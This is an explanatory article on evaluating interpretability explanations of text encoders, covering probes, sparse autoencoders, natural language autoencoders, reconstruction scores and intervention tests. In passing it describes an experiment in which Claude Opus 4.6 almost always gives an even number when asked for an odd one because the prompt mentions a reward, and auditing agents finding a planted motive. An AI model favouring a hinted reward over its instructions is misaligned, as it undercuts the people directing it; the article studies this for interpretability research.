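# How to test whether an explanation of a text encoder is causally correct

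## What a text encoder is and what causal understanding of it means

A text encoder is a trained neural network, or the first layers of one, that turns text into one or more vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Search engines, document classifiers and chatbots use these vectors. The numbers come from training and are unlabeled. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks, tries to identify what parts of a vector represent, such as the grammatical number of the subject or the topic.

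Such an explanation can be true, false or partly true, so researchers need ways to grade it. They commonly measure how well they can reconstruct the vector from the explanation, and how accurately a small classifier can predict the property it names from the vector. An explanation can score perfectly on both measures and still be wrong about what effect the vector has.

### From text to vectors

A text encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a learned table. The network's layers then update these vectors in sequence, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe an optional last step that combines the vectors, for instance by averaging, into one whose size doesn't depend on the text's length.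 A network with this step is a sentence encoder.

*Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a typical method. It starts with ordinary language models, in which each token's vector depends only on the tokens to its left, and removes that restriction so that the vector depends on the tokens on both sides. It then averages the resulting token vectors and scales the average to a standard length. The three Giga-Embeddings encoders produce vectors of 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 numbers. Training determines what closeness between two vectors means. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), a model trained to put paraphrases close together will not necessarily put a question close to its correct answer, because the two differ so much in wording.

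The other common form of text encoder is part of a language model, which predicts the next token of a text. The model's layers up to any chosen point form an encoder that outputs one vector for each token, called an activation or hidden state. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers and 512 numbers per token. Given "The man I saw yesterday", the model should continue with "is", not "are". It predicts the next token from the vector of "yesterday", so the information that "man" is singular has to pass from one token's vector to another's as the text moves through the layers. An explanation of activations therefore has to name a token and a layer, whereas an explanation of a sentence encoder's single vector does not.

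### What uses the vectors

A vector does nothing by itself. Something has to compute with it, and the general name for that something is the downstream reader.

For a sentence encoder, the reader is often a similarity measure, usually cosine similarity, which multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the vectors' lengths. The reader can also be a classifier. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations* (2026) describes one that screens articles for medical reviews using the fixed vectors of current encoders such as Google's EmbeddingGemma. The reader can also be a decoder, a network that turns the vector back into text, as in *SONAR* (2023), which pairs one with its sentence encoder. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) adds a network between the two that predicts the next sentence's vector from the vectors of the sentences so far. Inside a language model, the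 reader is all the layers above the cut.

Any claim about what a part of the vector does is a claim about a particular computation that uses the vector. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) froze its finished encoder and then continued training the decoder. The extra training changed the decoder's computation but not the vector the encoder gives each sentence, so a true statement about how the decoder uses coordinate 12, for example, could become false.

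### What an explanation looks like

An explanation is a claim about what a part of a representation (the vector or vectors for a text) stands for and what that part does. The part can take several forms.

The oldest kind of explanation is a probe direction. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from the vector. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and predicts "plural" if the sum is large enough. Its weights form a vector, θ, and the explanation is that the encoder represents grammatical number along the direction θ.

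A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the variant that Solinsky and Pakhomov train, the first half turns an activation h into a much longer list z = TopK(Wh + b), where TopK sets everything except the k largest values to zero. The second half rebuilds h as a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with the values in z as weights. Each entry is called a feature, and people name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. One feature of Pythia-70m responds most strongly to plural nouns for people, such as "men", "women" and "children". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, in which a feature must be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, so a dictionary entry would need experimental support to count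 as a feature. Solinsky and Pakhomov follow the looser usage of the SAE literature and call every entry a feature.

Sometimes one direction is too narrow, so an explanation uses a subspace, a block of several directions. Opitz and Frank built a sentence encoder, S3BERT, by training separate blocks of the vector to carry separate aspects of meaning, such as negation or quantity. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have an overall similarity score of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the quantity block lowers it.

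Finally, the explanation can be a sentence. A language model takes the vector as input and describes what the vector is supposed to hold. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a second model then tries to rebuild the vector from that description.

### Presence, rebuilding and use

A statement like "coordinate 1 encodes number" can mean at least three things. Write h for the representation and R for the reader.

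The claim that coordinate 1 represents number can mean that a classifier can predict the number from coordinate 1 for nearly every text. It can also mean that coordinate 1, perhaps together with a few other listed parts, is enough to rebuild h. The usual score for this is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average vector. Or it can mean that the reader uses coordinate 1 for number, so that changing its value changes R(h) in the way the explanation predicts.

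Only the claim about use involves the reader, R, so we could test the claims about presence and rebuilding without one.

If the verb depends on the number and the reader gets only h, then the number must be recoverable from h in some way, though not necessarily by a linear probe. A failed linear probe therefore does not prove that the number is missing. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes extractability as necessary but not sufficient for use, so a good probe score does little more than leave the claim about use possible.

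### An encoder with three numbers

The gap is easiest to see in an encoder small enough to check by hand. Suppose sentences differ only in grammatical number n, which is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and topic t, which is +1 for animals and −1 for machines. The encoder maps each sentence to the vector (n, n, t). The reader takes the verb form from coordinate 2 and the topic label from coordinate 3, and ignores coordinate 1.

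| Subject | Vector (n, n, t) | Verb | Topic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dogs | (+1, +1, +1) | are | animals |
| The dog | (−1, −1, +1) | is | animals |
| The pumps | (+1, +1, −1) | are | machines |
| The pump | (−1, −1, −1) | is | machines |

The explanation "number is read from coordinate 1" is false, yet a probe on coordinate 1 predicts the number with 100% accuracy across all four subjects. Keeping only coordinates 1 and 3, as a and b, and rebuilding each vector as (a, a, b) also recovers every vector exactly, for an FVE of 1.

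Replacing coordinate 1 of "The dogs" with coordinate 1 of "The dog" gives (−1, +1, +1). Coordinate 2 is still +1, so the reader still outputs "are". The same holds for every other pair of sentences, so swapping coordinate 1 changes the verb 0% of the time. Swapping coordinate 2 gives (+1, −1, +1), which changes the verb to "is" and leaves the topic label at "animals". This happens whenever the two sentences differ in number. When they agree in number, the swap replaces a value with itself and nothing should change. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual score for such swaps, therefore counts how often the output matches the explanation's prediction, not how often it changes.

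More data would not have fixed the probe, because coordinates 1 and 2 are equal for every sentence the encoder will ever receive. Any statistic about one is therefore also a statistic about the other. Only the swap produces a vector in which they differ, such as (−1, +1, +1).

The explanation can still be right for a different reader, such as cosine similarity. With the same vectors, the cosine similarity of "The dogs" and "The pumps" is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Swapping coordinate 1 of "The dogs" changes it to (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3. Coordinate 1 contributes one of the three equally weighted terms in the similarity score, although it has no effect on the choice of verb.

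### What each kind of evidence licenses

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about whether A goes together with B. Intervention questions are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability, along with the rule that evidence from one level does not justify claims at the level above.

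One example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers have found an association. They can say that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If they intervene by overwriting the activations and the rate of refusal changes, they can say that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

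Presence and rebuilding both belong at the level of association. Joshi and colleagues argue that even perfect rebuilding is weak evidence. If one function compresses the vector and another restores it, any reversible scrambling can be inserted between them, followed by its reversal, without changing the error. In the toy encoder, someone could keep the two values n + t and n − t. Half their sum is n and half their difference is t, so every vector can still be rebuilt exactly, although neither value stands for number or for topic. The sparsity of an SAE rules out some of these scramblings, but several different sparse dictionaries can still do about equally well.

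Claims about what an encoder uses are interventional if they describe what happens across many sentences. Claims about a single sentence are counterfactual and must meet stricter requirements. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know what it would have produced if its activations at layer 5 had been the ones from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer the background factors behind the actual run, make the change, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the standard experiment, which copies activations from one run into another, carries out only the change and lacks the causal model that the other steps need.

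This seems a bit too strict for a network with fixed weights. Anyone can rerun the same prompt with one activation replaced, and if the computation involves no chance, nothing else about the case has to be inferred. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept. Rerunning the toy encoder answers "What if coordinate 2 had been −1?", but the answer to "What if the sentence had been singular?" depends on what else would have changed, and in a large model somebody has to specify those changes. Joshi and colleagues leave open the question of when the two kinds of answer coincide.

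Researchers often word their claims more strongly than these distinctions allow. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models, with some human checking, grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims that received a score, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported, as when a probing result is reported as "the model encodes X". This figure depends on a strict reading of such verbs, and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "can be decoded from". When the team reclassified the claims that had a gap only because of conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. Both figures measure how common ambiguous wording is, not how many of the findings are wrong.

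### Grammatical number in real models

A coordinate that carries number and does nothing may look like a trick of the toy encoder. Trained models have something close to it.

Lasri and colleagues studied BERT, an early text encoder with 12 layers, on sentences like "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", where the model must prefer "goes" to "go". They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its prediction, and spurious if a probe can find it but the model does not rely on it. Linear probes read a noun's grammatical number almost perfectly from its vector at every layer. The team then erased the number by training a probe, removing the component of each vector along the probe's direction, and repeating this with new probes until no linear probe could find the number. Erasing it from the subject noun hurt BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8. After that layer,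 the number is like coordinate 1, in that a probe can still read it but the choice of verb no longer depends on it.

The choice of direction also matters. At the position of the missing verb, erasing the directions that probes had found there lowered accuracy, while erasing the directions they had found on nouns did little harm. The second result serves as a control because it suggests that removing directions from a vector doesn't by itself break BERT.

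Solinsky and Pakhomov report a similar surplus in Pythia-70m, where more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb. Outside toy encoders, how far the reader uses a part is a matter of degree, and a feature that affects the verb rarely accounts for the whole effect. In sentences like "The men that the dog sees", giving one plural feature the value it has in the matching singular sentence moved the model's verb preference 64% of the way to singular, on average. The reverse change moved the preference in singular sentences only 21% of the way to plural.

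Solinsky and Pakhomov also found the opposite problem, a feature in Pythia's fifth layer that can change the verb's number but that the model does not use to carry the subject's number across the clause. Setting this feature to a high value by hand strongly and consistently produced plural verbs, so later layers do respond to it. But its ordinary values followed the noun inside the relative clause ("dog" in the example above), not the subject that the verb has to agree with. They therefore also check that a candidate feature takes clearly different values in singular and plural contexts without intervention.

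## What reconstruction scores show and miss

The claim about rebuilding is easier to grade than the claims about presence and use, because grading it requires only the original vector and the rebuilt one, with no labels. Researchers use reconstruction to judge sparse autoencoders, and since 2026 they have also used it to train models that explain activations in plain English.

### Variance and what the reader needs

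With ĥ for the rebuilt version of an activation h, and h̄ for the average activation over a collection of texts, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector and E is the average over the texts. The top of the fraction is the error of the rebuild, and the bottom is the error of always guessing the average.

This formula weights each part of the vector by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much the reader depends on it. If we shrink the toy encoder's topic coordinate to a tenth of its size, the vectors become (n, n, 0.1t), and their total variance is 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01. A reader that uses only the sign of coordinate 3 still gets every topic right. A rebuild of the form (n, n, 0) has an error of only 0.01, and so an FVE of 0.995, but the reader can no longer tell animals from machines. A rebuild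 of the form (0, 0, 0.1t) has an FVE of only 0.005, even though it preserves every topic label.

### Loss with the rebuilt vector in place

SAE researchers therefore also replace h with ĥ, run the remaining layers, and record how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) calls this a key evaluation metric. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Because this test includes the later layers, an error in a coordinate they use raises the loss even if that coordinate hardly varies.

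The trouble with this measure is its scale. Papers often convert the rise into a share of "loss recovered":

1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Here "loss with zeros" is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. This loss is very high, which makes the denominator so large that almost any SAE scores above 90%. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, zeros raise it to 12.0, and the SAE raises it to 2.24. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.24/10 = 97.6%. But if loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, the model with this SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

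Those numbers are invented, but the result is realistic. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs for GPT-4, the largest with 16 million features. When that SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This test used one SAE at one layer, but tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs, and their errors can add up.

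In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) still describe the rise in loss as significant, even for SAEs trained with feedback from the language model. To reduce it, they keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model to work with it. The score improves partly because the language model has changed, so explanations built on the SAE then describe the adapted model, which may not compute in quite the same way as the original.

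A small rise in loss shows that the dictionary as a whole preserves most of what the later layers need, but it is weak evidence about any single feature or its label. The vector's raw coordinates also form a dictionary, with an FVE of 1 and no rise in loss, but they don't explain what the vector represents.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe vectors

Natural language autoencoders depend much more heavily on reconstruction, because its accuracy determines which sentences they learn to write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. It also warns that explanations can be wrong, and that mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than invented details about the text.

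*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from one layer of a frozen target model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scales them to length 1. It then uses two modified copies of the target model.

The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model. It gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, in which the activation replaces the starting vector of one special token, and it writes a few short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its vector for the last token into ĥ.

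Unmodified copies fail at this because a verbalizer not trained on activations in place of words writes nonsense. Both copies therefore start with supervised training. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads texts that break off at random points and summarizes what a model would have to be "thinking about" at each break. The verbalizer is trained to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

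The verbalizer then trains by reinforcement learning. It samples a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so descriptions that give small reconstruction errors become more likely. The reconstructor trains at the same time, by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. This training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs the team evaluated on three Claude models.

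That reward does not require the explanations to be in English. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The team also adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it had learned by the end of the supervised stage. An NLA explanation is therefore readable mostly because of the supervised start and the penalty, so its readability is not evidence that it is accurate.

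### Starting from false summaries

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tests how much the starting summaries matter. Zhang and Turner trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries in which Claude was told to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the claims in 1,000 explanations from each NLA against the original texts, giving partial credit.

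| Starting summaries | FVE when rebuilding from the summaries | FVE after reinforcement learning | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have almost the same reconstruction score, although one makes true claims about ten times as often as the other. This seems to be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final snippet of each summary, which describes the last token, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. A small true fragment can apparently account for most of the score, so the score depends very little on whether the rest of the explanation is true.

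Reinforcement learning does put some pressure on summaries to drop useless text, though. In another run, every starting summary included the same added sentence, a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation and takes up space that other words could use. A false sentence that varies with the activation can still help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

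These were small NLAs for a small model. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about a text's theme are true, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. These rates are far higher than those of their own NLAs, even though the Opus NLA has a lower FVE of 0.61.

### Picking out a vector and describing its role

So far, "true" has meant true of the input text. A causally correct explanation must also be true of what the vector does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot test whether an explanation meets this requirement.

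They distinguish the part of an explanation that identifies a vector from the part that characterizes it. In their example, one clause links the state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a second describes it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to find the right region of the space. In that case, the score would stay the same if we deleted the second clause or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Yet only the original version might describe the state's role correctly.

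In a working NLA, the extra clause will usually move the rebuilt vector at least a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but answer that the objective then rewards the clause for where it moves the vector, whether or not the clause is true. This seems right to me as a description of the objective, but it leaves open how often, in practice, the clauses that bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original are also true.

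Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld see the difference among false claims as a sign that the score tracks how close a claim is to the text. One could reply that a related false claim is partly true because it gets the theme right. All of the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims like "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

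Interventions provide evidence about causal claims. For example, when researchers replaced a model's "Texas" feature with a "California" one, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

### Whether better scores bring fewer false claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) graded NLA explanations with three automated judges, all based on the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The utility judge is given only the explanation and has to answer questions about the text, pick its true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The source-support judge also receives the original text, splits the explanation into claims, and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The writing judge counts passages that are unclear, inconsistent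 or repetitive.

In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, most claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. The share was 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B, 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B and 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The wrong claims often get the general subject right but the details wrong. One text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. A Qwen explanation correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave several invented names.

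Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions of future text from these figures. The percentages therefore cover only claims that a reader could check against the input, and give no error rate for claims about what the activation does.

The team also retrained NLAs for three models and followed them through training with a confabulation index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

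R is the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the supervised start. FVE correlated with this index at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a third open model.

These correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the false claims, because any two quantities that both rise during a training run will correlate. The index also combines two problems, bad claims and writing defects, and the writing defects seem to account for most of its rise. They rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to around 1.5, so they roughly doubled or more. The share of bad claims was already high and rose by at most about 11 percentage points.

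Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat while writing quality steadily declined. The safer conclusion from both groups' results is that false claims do not become rarer as the FVE rises, as they would if better reconstruction weeded them out.

### A true description that earns nothing

Lek and colleagues also give a small example in which a true and informative description gets no reward. Suppose activations are vectors of length 1 and four of them are equally likely: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstructor must also output a vector of length 1, as in an NLA.

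With no explanation, it might as well always guess that the activation points right. The squared error is then 0 if the activation points right, 4 if left, and 2 if up or down, for an average of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. Always guessing any other direction also gives an average of 2.

If the verbalizer writes "horizontal" whenever the activation is right or left, the explanation is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but it doesn't reduce the average error. If the reconstructor always guesses left, the error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so the average is still 2. If it guesses up, the error is always 2. The false word "vertical" would score equally well, because every guess averages 2 on the two horizontal vectors.

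The general formula explains why. If μ is the average of all the activations that could have produced a given explanation, the smallest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Right and left cancel, so μ is zero both with the word "horizontal" and without it. An explanation affects the reward only through the average of the vectors that fit it. Real activations will rarely cancel exactly, and we can't tell from the example how much true information NLAs lose in this way.

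The proposed fix, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original direction as right, so it earns a reward. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, this change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, while the explanations stayed about as useful on average. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the team notes that richer feedback does not guarantee a faithful account of the mechanism.

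### Flipping one claim at a time

Changing one claim and scoring the explanation again shows more directly which words a reconstruction depends on. Dingeto (2026) did this for the released Qwen NLA in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. The score r̃ is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is a perfect match. A claim counts as grounded if replacing it with a false alternative lowers r̃ by more than a set threshold.

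The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at the more lenient 0.02. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the procedure recovered that topic only 28% of the time.

The result also depends on edits that change exactly one claim. One of the two language models that Dingeto tried as an editor did this in only 68.4% of cases. Most of its other edits rewrote too much of the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was.

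The reconstructor evidently uses the general meaning of an explanation and not its exact phrasing. In tests with cruder changes to the explanations, paraphrasing lowered r̃ only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered their NLAs' FVE only slightly. Probes in Dingeto's study recovered specific facts from the activations much less well than the general topic, so the verbalizer probably filled in many details that were missing from the vector.

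A different failure appeared in small models that Dingeto trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation is known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. In the NLA's explanation, Mia was at a market with a mirror and went on to paint. This explanation scored 0.94. Flipping the true name "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, while flipping the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. The activation came from a point in the story before any activity had been mentioned, so "paint" could not have described anything in it.

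Dingeto calls such words private codes. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, "market" can come to signal a property of the vector that has nothing to do with markets. These codes developed in all five standard training runs.

To expose these codes, Dingeto rescored the explanations with a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor. Anyone who trains an NLA can run the same check, and it seems a sensible minimum for a reconstruction score. However, the evidence for codes comes mainly from very small models, and the released Qwen NLA appears to rely on the general topic instead.

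Even a claim that passes this check may concern information the model doesn't use. Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that a linear probe can still easily read chosen facts. In the story models, the explanations from new NLAs then gave those facts correctly almost every time, and the results from both reconstructors agreed. But Dingeto reports that such content can have no effect on behavior, and that patching the activation barely changed what the model did (an effect of about 0.003). Such content is like coordinate 1 of the toy encoder, except that it comes with a true description in English.

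### What improves with training

Reconstruction training makes explanations more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, and performance rose on all of them during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

Lek and colleagues tested whether explanations carried information more specific than the topic by pairing similar texts that give different answers to the same question. Explanations of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" should lead the utility judge to different answers about who lent the book. They measured how much more probability the judge gave the correct answer when shown the right explanation rather than the explanation of the paired text. This difference rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a logarithmic scale, mostly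 because the wrong explanation became more misleading. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew less, from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49.

So a reader can learn something specific about the text even from an explanation full of false details. That makes NLAs useful for generating hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. Anthropic's auditing agents uncovered a planted motive more often with an NLA than without one. But these tests measure what a reader can infer from an explanation, not whether the target model uses that information. A language model with the full input text would probably do well on them too.

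### From rabbit to mouse

The NLA's developers also tested some explanations by editing them, which is the best reply to the worry about use. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ends in "grab it". The model tends to end the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme in advance.

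To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two vectors, and the team took the difference, Δ. They then added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit redirected the rhyme about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or broken.

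This result shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into a direction that affects later layers in a way that matches the words. A high FVE alone would not have shown that. The result also shows that the activation at the line break can influence a rhyme several words later.

Changing the ending by pushing the activation toward "mouse" is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan for "rabbit" and that this plan normally produces the rhyme. A strong enough push might change the ending whatever the activation held before. Solinsky and Pakhomov's fifth-layer feature in Pythia is a reason to be cautious about this inference.

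A closer test is to replace the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited explanation. This did not change Opus 4.6's behavior, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The evidence for a plan at the tested location is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be only partly preserved in the rebuilt vector.

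The edit also tests very little of the explanation, which included an invented quotation about wearing a white jacket. The quotation appeared in both versions, so its contribution to Δ largely cancels, and a successful "mouse" rhyme does not show whether that part was accurate.

Another doubt is that the push might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it. To avoid this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a prompt that asks for an odd number but mentions a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the resulting direction made odd answers more common than a random direction did. This effect is harder to explain as the push making words from the edit more likely, because the edit was about rewards and the effect was on the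 choice of number. However, the setup is fragile, and the team could not reproduce the behavior through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state in this experiment affects the choice. They question whether it is a belief about the reward, as its discoverers suggest, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output could respond to the same push in the same way. They propose routinely using such edits to check each claim about a vector's role. If editing a claim does not change the rebuilt vector, the reconstruction score does not support that claim. If the vector does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behavior changes as it should if the claim is true.

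## What probe accuracy and label scores show and miss

Probe accuracy and label scores measure prediction rather than reconstruction. A probe predicts a property of a text from the text's vector, and the label of an SAE feature is used to predict which texts activate the feature.

### How researchers train and score a probe

To build a part-of-speech probe, researchers run the encoder on sentences whose words people have already tagged as nouns, verbs and so on. Each word then has a vector h and a correct tag. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where A is a table of weights, b is an offset, and softmax turns the results into one probability per tag. Training adjusts A and b to give the correct tags high probabilities, and leaves the encoder unchanged. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences and usually compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common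 tag.

A probe accuracy of 97% would not show that anything downstream uses parts of speech. The probe may have learned the tagging task from its own training data, or it may rely on something that merely correlates with the tags. Even if the vector carries parts of speech, the downstream component that reads it may not use them.

### Random tags as a control

If a vector preserves everything about a word, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. To measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such learning, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. No encoder could have learned these tags in its own training, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing which word has which tag. They then defined

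selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a text encoder from 2018, with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes had similar accuracy on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

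Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe look up tags word by word.

If that is right, selectivity depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found this problem with a probe that prompts the language model. The probe predicted random tags with 74.5% accuracy, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite.

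The random task also differs from real tagging in how it can be solved. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solver is therefore a pure lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Real tagging often requires context, which doesn't help with the random tags, so the difference between the two scores is hard to interpret.

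A more useful control tests for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching an activation into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so their predictions used more than position.

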